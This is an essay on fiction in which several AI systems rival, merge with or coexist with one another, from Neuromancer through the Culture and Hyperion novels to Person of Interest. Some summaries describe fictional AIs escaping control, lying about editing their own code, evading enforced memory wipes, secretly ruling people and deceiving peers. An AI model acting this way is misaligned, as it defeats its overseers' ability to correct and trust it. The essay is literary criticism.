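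But it is a thin picture of how such a world would work. Christie asks what humans have that the loa could want in exchange, and finds no clear answer in *Count Zero*. Without one, it's hard to tell whether these deals are trade, charity or a hobby. Csicsery-Ronay, who calls the second novel "penance for *Neuromancer*", thinks Gibson scattered its characters and plots to resist the first book's rush towards fusion, but judges the attempt a failure. The thriller plot keeps bringing them back together, and the Boxmaker escapes being used only because the loa kill Virek just in time.

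### Three readings of the merger

The simplest reading is that Wintermute and Neuromancer are two halves of one mind, but readers who find their merger natural have partly accepted the description given by Wintermute, which wants the merger. *The Creation and Dissolution of Binaries in William Gibson's Neuromancer* (Friesen, 2007) collects much of the evidence for this reading. Wintermute tells Case that dealing with it is like dealing with part of the left side of a man's brain after the lobes have been severed, and it calls Neuromancer its "other lobe". Their abilities also fit together, since Wintermute does nearly all the planning and only Neuromancer has a self. Neuromancer, however, calls Wintermute its brother, which suggests two separate minds that could reasonably prefer to stay apart.

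Others read the novel through the old division between mind and body. Case's story gives this reading plenty of support. He despises his flesh, which he thinks of as a prison, and longs for the bodiless pleasure of cyberspace, yet he walks away from an endless life on the beach, and the rage that carries him through the final break-in comes from his real body. The reading explains the merger less well because neither machine has a body in the ordinary sense. Taciuch instead describes the split between the machines as one between intellect and self.

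The religious reading has the most support in the novel's vocabulary. A Turing agent accuses Case of making a pact with a demon. Wintermute jokes about burning bushes, and the elders of the Rastafarian colony take its voice for a sign of the last days, although they later decide that it is a false prophet. *Hacking the Brainstem*, an article on metaphysics in cyberspace, notes that the merged entity doesn't deny being God when Case asks. But it doesn't claim to be God either, and its remark that "things are things" would be odd coming from a god. The sequels support this reading better because people in them worship the entity's fragments, though Beauvoir treats the religious names partly as a convenient way of talking about software.

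Friesen notes that characters on opposite sides use both holy and demonic language about the same machines, and concludes that Gibson meant the machines to be unknowable. She also cites the critic Randy Schroeder, who found that readers either treat the AIs as a supernatural mystery or dismiss them as software following its original program. These views are compatible, because Wintermute follows its program throughout, but neither it nor anyone else could predict the result.

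### How Gibson plotted the book

Gibson told the critic Larry McCaffery, in *An Interview with William Gibson*, that he had published only a handful of short stories when the editor Terry Carr recruited him to write the novel that became *Neuromancer*. He agreed almost without thinking and then panicked. Because he was so inexperienced, he wanted "some kind of traditional plot armature", so he chose the down-and-out criminal who gets one last big job. He rewrote the first two thirds a dozen times, partly to hide the shabbier coincidences. He never had a clear idea of the ending, except that "they had to score big".

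The merger in *Neuromancer* works very well as the goal of a heist. It is a bigger prize than money, it gives each member of the gang a task, and its purpose can stay hidden until late in the book. The heist came first and the merger suits it, but this doesn't prove that Gibson chose the merger purely for convenience.

Gibson also admitted that when he wrote *Neuromancer* he didn't know computers had disk drives, and that he was disappointed to find something like an old record player inside his first one. He said the computers in his books were "simply a metaphor for human memory". That gives some support to the two-halves reading, because a planner without memories of its own and a keeper of memories without plans together resemble a damaged person. It also means the novel offers very little evidence about what real AI systems would do if they met.

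### Tron, Software and Deus Ex

Two works from 1982 had already presented the merger as a threat. One was Disney's film *Tron*, which Paul Brians, in the study guide *William Gibson*, credits with popularising the idea of virtual reality inside a computer. In the film, the Master Control Program runs a software company's network. It began as a chess program and has grown by taking over other programs and their functions, which makes it larger but produces nothing new. Its next targets are the Pentagon and the Kremlin. It forces programs it has no use for to fight to the death in video games. Tron, a security program, destroys it in a duel with help from a human hacker pulled into the machine, and the captured programs go free.

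Rudy Rucker's novel *Software* treats absorption into a larger mind as a political dispute. Its robots, the boppers, have thrown off human control on the Moon and evolved into many forms. The big boppers, huge stationary machines, want the small mobile ones to merge with them into a single mind. Some of the small ones are tempted, while others see no difference between joining and being eaten, and the dispute becomes a civil war. The big boppers make humans a similar offer of immortality as software, which involves taking the brain apart. *Software* came out before *Neuromancer*, in which the AI Neuromancer also objects to losing itself, but the small boppers who resist are willing to fight over it.

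The video game *Deus Ex* (2000) returns to rival AIs. A conspiracy called Majestic 12 has built an AI, Daedalus, to watch the world's communications for terrorists. Daedalus classifies its own makers as terrorists and starts helping their enemies, so they release a second AI, Icarus, against it. The two meet on the network and fuse into a new AI called Helios. As in *Colossus*, the fusion happens before the end and the human struggle goes on. Helios decides that it should govern humanity but needs a human partner to do it well, and it wants the hero, JC Denton, instead of the conspirator who had planned to be that partner. The player chooses whether Denton joins with Helios and rules, hands power to an older secret society, or blows up the hub of the world's communications, which would leave nobody able to govern the planet.

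## 1987 to 2017: novels in which many artificial minds coexist

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987–2012) and Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) are the strongest counterexamples to the idea that stories with several AI systems end in a duel or a merger. Both are full of artificial minds, and most are still active and separate at the end. Dan Simmons's four Hyperion novels (1989–1997) and C. Robert Cargill's *Sea of Rust* (2017) also begin with many machine minds, but their plots narrow to a war.

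The number of relationships a writer could portray grows quickly with the number of minds. Two rivals have one relationship, but ten have 45 and thirty have 435 (*n* systems form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs). No novel can follow 435 relationships, so a few characters or messages have to stand for the rest.

| Work | Systems that matter | What they compete for | What carries the plot | State at the end |
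|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Excession* (a Culture novel) | Over thirty named ships, perhaps ten with real influence | Control of policy | Letters between ships; an estranged couple | Coexistence |
| Hyperion novels | Three parties in one machine civilisation | Humanity's fate and a machine god | Informants, a detective, dreams | People in revolt against the machines |
| *Accelerando* | Too many to count | Matter, energy and other minds | One family and its robot cat | Coexistence, mostly out of sight |
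| *Sea of Rust* | Several mainframes, then two | Robots to absorb | A scavenger robot who narrates | War |

### Letters between ships

The Culture is an interstellar society of people, robots and Minds, which are AIs far more intelligent than any human. Most Minds run starships or space habitats. Nothing that people want is scarce, so there is no money, and the Minds do most of the organising. *Excession* (1996) has Minds as its main characters, while the other Culture books usually follow a person who works for the society's diplomats or spies.

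A black sphere that seems to be older than the universe appears at the edge of Culture space and resists every attempt to examine it. An informal committee of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang tries to manage the response. The Affront, an expanding species systematically cruel to its subject peoples and to its own females, captures a store of mothballed Culture warships and tries to claim the sphere. Some members of the committee have secretly arranged the theft to give the Culture an excuse for war, because they believe the Affront's cruelty has to be stopped by any means.

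The Minds compete for control over what the Culture does, since each has all the energy and material it could use and can gain little else at another's expense. They also agree about most things and care what the others think of them. The ship *Grey Area* disgusts other Minds because it reads people's minds without permission. They shun it and call it by an obscene nickname, but they don't confine it or remove its engines.

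Force plays a small part in this balance. The *Sleeper Service*, an eccentric ship that has nominally left the Culture, turns out to have 80,000 remote-controlled warships on board. If one ship can build a navy in secret, its neighbours' weapons can't be restraining it. The Culture stays multipolar mainly because its Minds don't want to rule it, and they don't want to because Banks wrote them that way. The Minds share so many values that the Culture is almost a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but the quarrel over the Affront shows that some of them will still deceive the rest. Banks compared the behaviour of some of them to that of "barbarian kings presented with the promise of gold in the hills".

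At the end of the book, the sphere sends a wave of destructive energy towards the *Sleeper Service*, which in desperation transmits a complete copy of its mind into the sphere. The attack stops and the sphere vanishes without a duel or a merger, and the short war ends. An epilogue reveals that the sphere was a bridge for beings who travel between universes, and that it also judged the locals not ready to learn about them. The conspirators have failed to keep their secret, but the Minds carry on as before and are still arguing in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), the last book of the series.

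Banks makes all this readable by printing the Minds' correspondence. Messages open with a line of codes giving the sender and recipient, like an email header, and the text is often funny. The form suits a conspiracy because the headers show who has been left out. When two suspicious ships, the *Serious Callers Only* and the *Shoot Them Later*, write only to each other, the reader can see a faction forming. Each letter also covers one relationship at a time, which helps the reader keep track of a society of thirty ships.

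But letters make the Minds sound like clever people. Matthews (2023) notes in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* that relatively few science fiction authors have tried to narrate non-human minds from the inside. Entering another person's mind is already hard, and a mind with different senses and motives may have experiences that human language can't describe. Banks mentions that Minds amuse themselves by imagining universes with different physical laws, which is presumably closer to their actual lives, but he soon returns to the letters. Readers disagree about how well the letters work. A Kirkus reviewer called the book brilliantly inventive but "a mess", and thought that chattering spaceships didn't make up for the absence of real characters. The novelist Peter Tieryas, looking back in 2015, enjoyed the Minds' conversations.

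The *Sleeper Service* will go to the sphere only if a diplomat called Genar-Hofoen comes aboard to see Dajeil, a former lover who has lived alone on the ship for forty years with her pregnancy suspended. Banks thus makes the movements of a ship with 80,000 warships depend on whether two people can settle an old quarrel. This gives the reader somebody to care about, but it also gives the most powerful Mind in the story the job of reconciling former lovers.

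### Three parties with spokesmen

The AIs in Simmons's Hyperion novels belong to the TechnoCore, a civilisation that broke away from human control centuries before the story. It advises the Hegemony, a human government of more than 200 planets, and gave humanity the farcasters, portals that let people step from one planet to another.

The Core has three parties. The Stables want to keep living alongside humanity, the Volatiles want to get rid of it, and the Ultimates care most about building an Ultimate Intelligence, a kind of machine god. Unlike the Culture's Minds, these parties have aims that can't all be satisfied. If the Volatiles succeed, the Stables lose something they need, and the Ultimates' god might make all three parties obsolete.

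Readers learn about the Core's parties from informants. In *Hyperion* (1989), Johnny, an AI with a human body and the reconstructed personality of the poet John Keats, hires the detective Brawne Lamia to find out who murdered him, and the case leads them to the Core's internal politics. In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), Ummon, a Core AI who has the name of a Zen master and the same liking for riddles, explains much more. Much of the second book consists of the dreams of another reconstructed Keats, which lets Simmons show events on several planets through one observer.

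This is an efficient way to explain a divided civilisation, but it reduces each party to a single opinion. A character describes what the Volatiles want, but the reader never learns whether some Volatiles want it less than others or what it would take to change their minds. It isn't clear what stops one party from eliminating the rest. The Core secretly does some of its computing with the brains of people who use the farcasters, which gives the Stables a good argument for patience. Simmons says much less about how the parties bargain, vote or threaten one another.

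The divisions matter less as the war with humanity grows. At the end of the second book, the leader of the Hegemony has the farcaster network destroyed to cut off the Core. The other two novels take place nearly three centuries later, when the Core is working through the Catholic Church. The Core supplies the Church with cruciforms, parasites that bring the dead back to life. It also murders people when it needs more brainpower. One smooth-talking figure, Councillor Albedo, usually represents it.

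Reviewers of these later books treated the Core as a single villain. Kirkus Reviews lists defeating the "hostile" TechnoCore among the hero's tasks in *Endymion* (1996), and Publishers Weekly, reviewing *The Rise of Endymion*, asks what the renegade Core's "true plans" are. Short reviews have to simplify, but few reviewers would describe the Culture's quarrelling ships as having one plan.

In *The Rise of Endymion* (1997), the heroine, Aenea, is burned to death, and her dying thoughts reach most of humanity and start a widespread rebellion against the Church and the Core. The ending isn't strictly a duel, because people do the fighting, but it also leaves no visible balance among the Core's parties. The series does include a duel in the far future, between the machines' Ultimate Intelligence and another that developed from humanity, and their war affects the characters' own time.

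Simmons does include a much less tidy history of the Core. In the acknowledgements to the last novel, reprinted in its Czech edition, Simmons (2021) thanks Kevin Kelly for his account in *Out of Control* of artificial life evolving from tiny creatures. The biologist Thomas Ray had run such experiments, letting a self-copying program of 80 instructions multiply and mutate in a computer's memory. Shorter programs appeared that could copy themselves only by using their neighbours' code, and then programs that could resist these parasites. Simmons gives the Core a similar ancestry, which helps explain why it lives off human brains.

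That is an ecosystem of systems with no designer or leader, but in the novel it is history that one character explains to others. Even in the acknowledgements, Simmons again treats the Core as a single character, thanking a friend for going into cyberspace to recover about forty pages of the story that the TechnoCore had seized.

### An economy and a cat

In *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), companies become life forms. Its first hero, Manfred Macx, is an inventor who gives his ideas away, and in the second chapter he sets out to "set the companies free". By the sixth, there are enough of them to sue one another in deep space. Manfred's daughter Amber rules a small kingdom in orbit around Jupiter, which has the leading law court in the outer solar system. In one of her cases, a plaintiff whom Amber knows only as a radar blip thirty light-minutes away is suing a half-conscious corporate pyramid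 scheme that seems determined to convert every other intelligence in the region to its way of thinking. The countersuits allege that the plaintiff has broken copyright, patent and trade secrecy laws merely by discussing the scheme's intentions.

The case is a good example of rivalry without a duel. Two non-human systems want incompatible things and fight in a court that neither controls. Amber has deliberately made corporate litigation there unpleasant, which should discourage them from suing too often. The lawsuit takes up one paragraph. Amber has left it to her judge and gone to visit another colony, and the story follows her there, through a large meal and a conversation about whether her father will come to stay.

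The lawsuit is a flashback. In the chapter's main story, a copy of Amber wakes up inside an alien computer system. A ghostly voice that calls itself "we-us" tells her that she is about eighty thousand light-years from Earth, that humans are extinct, and that she has been banked as an asset against trades in "human species futures". It wants her to deal with a monster that is interfering with its commerce. The monster turns out to be Aineko, her family's robot cat, who says they are only about sixteen light-years from home. According to Aineko, the main form of life there is a "corporate ecosphere" in which legal instruments breed, copy themselves, and rob passing minds to use as currency.

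None of the four works comes closer to showing an ecosystem of systems in the present tense. Even here, a ghost has to speak for the ecosphere and a talking cat has to explain it. The ghost's muddled pronouns remind the reader that the speaker is a group, but in the scene the group acts as a single dishonest employer.

By the last chapter, posthuman minds called the Vile Offspring have taken apart the planets of the solar system to build computers around the Sun. Marszalski points out in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, an article on the novel, that economists of every ideology have always started from the problem of scarcity. Stross removes most of that problem for the surviving humans, who live in comfortable habitats where a machine will make anybody a free pair of trousers. But matter and energy are still limited for the Offspring, and other civilisations that turned their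 planets into computers have collapsed.

Distance is mainly what protects people from these giants. The habitats orbit cold, dim stars where a large intelligence would have little reason to go, and the narrator remarks that there seem to be "advantages to not being too intelligent". In ecological terms, people survive by occupying a different niche, trading among themselves and taking no part in what Stross calls the higher-order economies of the posthuman, whose "idle muttering" they can barely understand.

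The plot therefore depends on the Macx family, whose marriages, divorces and copies fill the book. Kirkus Reviews calls the novel a "generational saga". Aineko is with the family from the beginning and, it turns out, manipulates them for much of that time. In *Survivor*, the last chapter, Manfred's granddaughter-in-law realizes that the cat is the body of a vast intelligence, and that this body exists only to provide "a point of personal interaction for people to focus on", as it also does for the novel's readers.

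Aineko has returned because it needs somebody who knows Manfred to judge whether a message is genuine. The message came from the far edge of an alien communications network, supposedly from another copy of Manfred, and offers a route to the deepest thinkers in the universe. It could be a trap, a risk that any two powerful systems might face when they meet, so Aineko doesn't dare let it into its own mind.

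Aineko could use its own detailed model of Manfred, but that model knows too much about Aineko, and a hostile message might extract that knowledge. Deleting the dangerous memories wouldn't help, because the gaps would also reveal information. So Aineko asks for an old copy of Manfred from an archive. It will shut this copy in a sealed simulation with the message, accept a single yes or no, and destroy everything inside. When Manfred asks whether his copy could be spared, Aineko replies that a copy who expected to be rescued after answering yes would have a reason to lie, and that releasing him would give the message a way out of the simulation.

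The scene shows why dealing with an unknown mind is so risky. Aineko can't verify the message without exposing something valuable, and the precaution that makes the check reliable also makes it cruel. Trade between such systems would be difficult even if both wanted it. Stross never shows whether this message is honest.

Instead, a seven-year-old clone of Manfred called Manni, who has a bony scythe for a third arm, kills the cat, though the intelligence behind it is unharmed. Manfred concludes that the cat provoked the attack on purpose, because it wanted to leave the family for good and "figured a sense of cathartic closure would help". Stross writes what looks like the abrupt end of a duel, then has Manfred explain that a machine staged it because people like such endings.

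### From many mainframes to two

Cargill's *Sea of Rust* begins thirty years after the robots' uprising and fifteen years after the last human died. Most of the world now belongs to One World Intelligences, mainframes that each contain the minds of huge numbers of robots. There were once several, but they fought and absorbed one another, and the two that matter now are CISSUS and VIRGIL.

They compete for robots. A robot that joins one gives up its memories and separate personality, and its body becomes a limb of the larger mind. A robot that refuses is likely to be hunted down. Like the small boppers in Rudy Rucker's *Software*, the free robots see little difference between such a merger and being eaten.

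Unlike the Culture, Cargill's world is unstable, and its rules favor an ending in which only one system is left. Every robot that a mainframe absorbs gives it more knowledge and another body to fight with, so each success makes the next one easier. A mainframe that stopped growing would soon be weaker than one that continued. CISSUS and VIRGIL seem to coexist only because neither is yet strong enough to defeat the other.

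The narrator, Brittle, is a robot built to care for people who now scavenges in the wasteland of the former American Midwest. Brittle's chapters about the present alternate with chapters on the history of the war. The free robots have a small economy based on spare parts. A failing robot needs parts from its own model, so Mercer, who is the same model as Brittle, is both the character most like Brittle and the most dangerous one to meet. Similarly, members of one species can compete more with each other than with other species because they need the same food and shelter.

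This is the most convincing part of the book's world, and it survives only where the mainframes haven't arrived. Brittle can describe an attack by CISSUS in detail but can't know what CISSUS and VIRGIL think of each other. The reader learns about their rivalry, which will decide everyone's future, through rumour and history.

Even the resistance depends on a merger. Brittle ends up escorting Rebekah, a robot carrying part of TACITUS, an older mainframe whose pieces are scattered among several robots. The characters' best hope is to reassemble TACITUS, which may then be able to fight the other mainframes. *Sea of Rust* follows a series of duels and forced mergers but doesn't quite reach a final duel, since its climax is a battle over Rebekah's cargo and the wider war is still going on.

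### What holds these worlds together

Banks and Simmons keep their books readable by giving the machines voices, but the machines then come across as people with unusual jobs. Stross gives much of his economy no voice, as Lem did with the metal insects of *The Invincible*. His book stays readable because it follows the Macx family's arguments, but the economy fades into the background. Scholars of narrative have studied why processes with no central actor are so hard to tell as stories.

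Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, thinks treating AI as a person does damage. Many of the harms that AI causes, such as greater economic inequality or the erosion of privacy, have no good equivalent in the behaviour of one bad individual, so stories about machine uprisings make them harder to understand. On this view, *Sea of Rust* would be the least useful of the four novels, since its world comes from an uprising. *Accelerando* does better when it shows companies routinely robbing passing minds, though the story then focuses on the cat again.

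Walton grants that some of this is probably unavoidable, and cites a novel that makes the habit less comfortable. In A. E. Currie's *Death Ray* (2022), three AIs are modelled in different ways on the same dead man, Ray Creek. The other characters can't help thinking of each one as Ray, though they can't all be him. Currie does this with a small cast, which suggests that the number of minds matters less than whether the reader can treat each of them as an ordinary person.

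In *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction, Fact, and Our Dreams for the Future* (2020), a discussion among six novelists, Malka Older asks for fiction with "a complicated evolutionary history for AI, with trends and missteps". Curtis Chen says most cautionary tales are about general-purpose systems that magically become godlike, and would prefer stories about specialised AIs that have to cope with their own blind spots. Fran Wilde suspects people still want "one-AI-to-rule-them-all", even if nobody can afford to build it.

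Even the two strongest counterexamples are limited as arguments that coexistence could last. Banks's Minds have no shortages and hardly any ambition to rule, so they have little reason to destroy one another. Stross's humans survive largely by living where the more powerful minds don't want to be. Simmons comes closer to the difficult case because his three parties have opposed aims and share the same machinery, but he never explains what keeps them from attacking one another. Amber's court is the only institution in the four works that seems designed to prevent such attacks, but she is at lunch when the pyramid scheme's case comes up.

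## 2011 to 2026: Person of Interest and later duels on screen

*Person of Interest* ran for 103 episodes and ended with one AI system destroying its rival, although the show's creator, Jonathan Nolan, didn't expect real AI to develop that way. In Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include A.I.*, an interview from the end of the third season, he said that new forms of life on Earth have seldom converged. He thought a period of "competing organisms online" was likelier, whether short or very long, with a pantheon of intelligences using people against one another. He compared this to the Cretaceous, but the burst of new life forms he describes sounds more like the Cambrian.

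### Two systems for the same job

The series, which Noessel's survey of AI on screen rates highly, starts as a crime drama. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, builds the Machine for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It searches emails, phone calls and camera footage for terrorists. It also detects people planning ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant, so Finch hires a former CIA agent, John Reese, to prevent them. The Machine gives them only a social security number, and they have to work out whether its owner is the victim or the killer.

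Finch feared the AI he was building. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine* counts 43 versions. One learned to care, and the others tried to escape, to kill Finch or to kill other versions. An early version added code to itself and lied about it. Finch shut down the 42 failures, so the Machine was the only version left when the first episode began.

He also made the surviving version delete its memory every midnight and rebuild itself 1.618 seconds later (the golden ratio), keeping only its core code and the terrorism cases. Nobody could alter it without access to its hardware. The Machine got around the deletions by inventing a human identity, founding a company and paying employees to type its encrypted memories back in. After a virus gave Finch the chance to set it free, it moved itself into the national electricity grid.

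Arthur Claypool designed Samaritan for a similar government project. John Greer, a former British spy who runs a private intelligence company called Decima, rebuilds it and offers it to a senator as a system that will obey the government, unlike the Machine. Greer also creates a reason for the senator to accept something so controversial. He has secretly recruited the leader of Vigilance, a violent group opposed to surveillance, and when a bomb goes off in the building where Vigilance has put officials on trial, the senator lets him switch Samaritan on. When Samaritan asks for instructions, Greer asks what its commands are for him.

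Nolan told Gizmodo that Greer had lived through the Blitz and the Cold War and concluded that "humans make terrible rulers". The idea of a second system came partly from *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, and an elevator scene in the third season includes the voice of Colossus. In Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, Nolan said that the Americans weren't the only people to develop an atom bomb, so the writers "couldn't resist the possibility of a second Machine".

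### A war that nobody notices

Samaritan goes online at the end of episode 68, which leaves 35 episodes, or about 25 hours, for its war with the Machine. That is much longer than the entire film in which Colossus and Guardian merge, which runs less than two hours.

| Episode | First shown | What happens between the systems |
|---|---|---|
| "Deus Ex Machina" | May 13, 2014 | Samaritan goes online |
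| "The Cold War" | December 16, 2014 | They talk through human speakers |
| "YHWH" | May 5, 2015 | Samaritan nearly destroys the Machine |
| "ShotSeeker" | May 17, 2016 | The Machine loses every simulated contest |
| ".exe" | June 14, 2016 | Finch releases a virus that will kill both |
| "return 0" | June 21, 2016 | A copy of the Machine destroys the last copy of Samaritan |

The Machine's side spends most of this time in hiding. Before Samaritan starts up, a hacker called Root, who treats the Machine as a god and often speaks for it, plants servers that stop Samaritan from recognising seven people. Finch, Reese, Root and Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin, then live under false identities. Soave writes in *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine* that the heroes come to accept that they can't beat Samaritan and that hiding is the best they can do.

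Samaritan also has reason to stay hidden, because people who don't know they have a ruler can't organise against it. Nolan told Bryant in an interview in *Postmortem* that Samaritan was trying to improve the world without anyone being able to trace the changes back to it. He thought this was plausible, and argued in Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet* that modern people no longer look for a god behind the weather and are so used to conspiracy theories that they might refuse to believe in a real conspiracy.

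The producers had practical reasons too. Nolan told Gizmodo that very strange dystopias can be "distancing", and he wanted viewers to recognise New York. His favourite game was to suppose that the AI takeover had already happened. According to TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Tease the 'Delicious Fun' Series Finale* (2016), the writers discussed season after season when to have the "press conference moment", in which the public would find out, but always decided against it. Nolan found it tragic that such a large contest could happen without anybody knowing.

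By keeping the war secret, the writers also kept it between two sides, an effect the producers don't mention. If the public had learned about Samaritan, Congress, foreign governments and other technology companies would all have had to respond, and some would probably have built systems of their own.

### What the systems need people for

Neither system has a body, so each needs people to carry hardware, guard buildings and shoot at the other side's people. Samaritan mostly uses them as tools. It rigs an election for governor of New York and then has the winner killed, which puts her deputy in office. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Claire Mahoney*, it finds one recruit, a gifted student whose parents have died, through a puzzle she solves. After capturing Shaw, it tests whether she will lead it to the Machine by putting her through thousands of simulated escapes, and viewers watch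 number 6,741 believing it is real.

The Machine usually gives its people a number and lets them decide what to do, but it doesn't always tell them what they are working for. The employees who retype its memories don't know whose they are. When it moves into the power grid, its staff install boxes that they aren't allowed to look inside, and Person of Interest Wiki notes that one person who looked inside disappeared.

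### Two offers

The systems hold talks only once, in "The Cold War". To draw the Machine out, Samaritan suppresses crime in New York, then lets it surge when the Machine still won't talk. Root then goes to a school and sits opposite a boy named Gabriel, who speaks for Samaritan. The A.V. Club's review of the episode, *Person Of Interest*, praises how much the staging of this scene communicates.

The exchange is hardly a serious negotiation. According to TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap*, Samaritan declares itself a god and says that it will destroy the Machine. It leaves open only whether the Machine will let its human agents die too, and offers no truce or division of territory. Soon afterwards, Samaritan attacks the stock market.

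A better offer might not have helped. The Machine survives because Samaritan can't find it, and almost any agreement that Samaritan could check would require the Machine to reveal its location. Nothing would then stop Samaritan from breaking its word. This form of the commitment problem is especially bad for the weaker side.

The other offer comes in ".exe", when Greer captures Finch and proposes that the Machine join Samaritan in ruling the world. Finch refuses because of the harm Samaritan has done. This is the closest the war comes to a peaceful settlement between the two systems, but Person of Interest Wiki's *Destruction of Samaritan* explains that Greer is really testing whether the Machine has the password to Finch's virus, which could destroy Samaritan. Finch's answers suggest that it doesn't, so Greer locks them both in a room and has the air removed, sacrificing himself to protect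 Samaritan. The Machine gets Finch out by flashing the door code on his phone in Morse.

### How the losing side wins

By the end of the fourth season, Samaritan has more or less won. The Machine reveals its location to save Finch and Root, and Samaritan cuts the electricity to trap it. Finch and Root compress the Machine's core code onto memory chips in a briefcase. "Yes, Samaritan won," Nolan told Bryant, though he added that things could only improve from that low point. CBS had not yet renewed *Person of Interest*, so the series could have ended with Samaritan in control.

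In the fifth season the team rebuilds the Machine on a cluster of 300 PlayStation 3 consoles. Finch and Root then put small clones of the two systems in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and let them fight. In "ShotSeeker" Finch reports that the Machine has lost in all ten billion outcomes.

If a system has probability *p* of winning each of *n* independent contests, its chance of winning at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten billion contests, a one-in-three-billion chance of winning each would have given the Machine about a 96% chance of winning at least once. Because it won none, its real chance per contest was almost certainly lower than one in three billion, at least in the kind of fight Finch was simulating.

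After Samaritan's agents kill Root, Finch stops relying on a fair fight and steals ICE-9, a computer virus that will destroy both systems and damage the world economy. Nolan called it the "nuclear" option in TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets*. The comparison is slightly odd in a series about a cold war, because nuclear weapons served mainly as a deterrent in the real one. Finch could have threatened to release ICE-9 unless Samaritan accepted limits, but he never does. He releases it even after Samaritan makes a last argument that the virus will kill the Machine as well.

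In the finale, Samaritan still has a backup on an isolated server in a Federal Reserve vault, where the virus can't reach it. Finch and Reese break in and infect the server, but one compressed copy escapes to a Russian satellite, where it can wait until the virus has died out. Only a copy of the Machine can follow it, and somebody has to send that copy from a rooftop antenna that Samaritan is about to hit with a missile. Finch plans to go, but the Machine directs him to the wrong roof because of an earlier agreement with Reese. Reese completes the upload and dies, and the Machine's copy defeats Samaritan's in orbit.

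It isn't clear why the Machine wins this time. ICE-9 may have evened the fight by stripping Samaritan of its cameras, agents and computing power, leaving two small programs. But the clones in the cage were also small and isolated, and there the Machine lost every time. Perhaps it had learned something since then. SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* (2016), a review published just before the finale, complained that after so many simulated defeats even one more hour seemed "a real rush job" for ending Samaritan's story.

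### Why only one system is left

The producers had settled part of the human characters' ending long before they wrote it. Nolan told TVLine that Reese "always had a bullet with his name on it". He told TV Insider that the way to stop an unstoppable force is "through a great deal of sacrifice", and that the idea was always for somebody to pick up the phone at the end. In the last scene, Shaw answers a ringing payphone and finds that the Machine is still at work.

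These two decisions leave little room for any other outcome. The phone can't ring unless the Machine survives, and Reese's death would seem wasted if Samaritan were still running the next morning. A truce would have made his sacrifice unnecessary, and after a merger the voice on the phone would have been partly Samaritan's. Nolan thought the series was about the Machine learning to use its powers gracefully, and it would have been strange to end that story with the Machine sharing its future with a rival.

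Money and scheduling also shaped the fifth season. CBS ordered only 13 episodes, and Nolan told TVLine that the network didn't allow a fully serialised season. Some episodes therefore covered self-contained crimes, though SpoilerTV would have preferred more of the war. The writers also finished without knowing whether the series was over, since CBS confirmed the cancellation months after filming ended. They needed an ending that would work either way, and having the hero survive and the villain lose served that purpose very well.

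The writers had considered involving other AIs. Nolan told Gizmodo during the fourth season that Samaritan might want to destroy them early in their development or cultivate them, and that the writers would keep exploring the question. But no third system of comparable power ever joins the war. One would have changed the war a great deal, because the Machine could have looked for an ally and Samaritan would have risked being outnumbered.

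The length of the series left time for a stolen election, a year of false identities, a failed negotiation and a defeat that lasted from one season to the next, which a film could hardly have fitted in. For dozens of episodes the two systems share a city while they spy on each other and fight through their agents. This isn't stable coexistence, since Samaritan is hunting the Machine throughout, but until the last two episodes turn it into a duel, it is much closer to a long rivalry than anything in *Colossus*.

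### One good system and one bad one

Plageman told Gizmodo that because nobody knows whether an AI would have a sense of morality, he and Nolan decided to create one that does and one that may not. He told Raftery, in *Person of Interest's Final Season*, that Samaritan isn't necessarily concerned about harming humanity on the way to its goal, whereas Finch would never allow the Machine to hurt anyone.

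"If-Then-Else", which follows the episode where the attack on the stock market begins, shows where the Machine's principles come from. Finch's team is trapped, and the Machine simulates one plan after another, but its friends die in each. Flashbacks show Finch teaching it chess years earlier. He says he doesn't enjoy the game, because nobody should assign values to people and sacrifice them, and that anyone who treats life like chess deserves to lose. The Machine finally chooses a plan with a 2.07% chance of survival. Shaw's arrival raises this to 22.48%, and she then stays behind under fire so that the others can escape.

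The plots complicate this contrast. In the third season the Machine wants the team to kill a congressman whose support would help bring Samaritan online, and Reese and the others refuse. In the finale it hires snipers, who kill three corrupt policemen to save Reese and a colleague. Samaritan also kills gangsters and reduces crime. Nolan told Bryant that Samaritan was trying to make the world better but lacked the careful training that Finch gave the Machine. Both systems watch everyone without permission, predict what people will do and secretly arrange their lives, but they differ in how extreme their methods are and in who trained them.

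The contrast also leaves out the option of having no such system at all. *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction* (Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez 2016), a study of the first four seasons, argues that the series reinforces the fearful atmosphere after 9/11 by making events seem inevitable and ordinary people powerless. The fifth season adds evidence for this argument. When Finch hesitates to release the virus, the Machine simulates a world in which he never built it, and Samaritan takes over there without opposition. The simulation is a version of the argument that good systems could check bad ones, but it also implies that a world without any such system was never possible. Finch has only the Machine's word for this, and the Machine is hardly neutral about whether it should have existed, although it is using the simulation to persuade him to release a virus that will kill it.

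The moral contrast helps least with rivals that differ mainly in who owns them. Suppose another government had hired a programmer as careful as Finch to build a second Machine that protected a different country. Each system would be kind to its own people and distrust the other system. Viewers would have no obvious reason to want either one destroyed, and a deal between them would look much more attractive than using a virus to destroy one. The Cold War comparison fits this version better than the series' own, because both superpowers had many people worth protecting.

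Nolan told Gizmodo that the Machine was less like a person than like the CIA, which in 1959 had one group planning to assassinate Fidel Castro and another down the hall trying to befriend him. On that view, a conflict could happen inside one system as well as between two. By the finale, though, the Machine talks in Root's voice and appears to Finch in her form. This is moving to watch, but the Machine now seems more like one person than a set of competing groups.

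### Four later contests

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), a merger decides a duel between two AIs. Ultron, a peacekeeping program that decides to exterminate humanity, seems to destroy Tony Stark's older assistant, JARVIS, but JARVIS has hidden itself across the internet. Stark combines JARVIS with an alien gem and a body that Ultron made for itself. The resulting being, Vision, shuts Ultron out of the internet and destroys its last robot.

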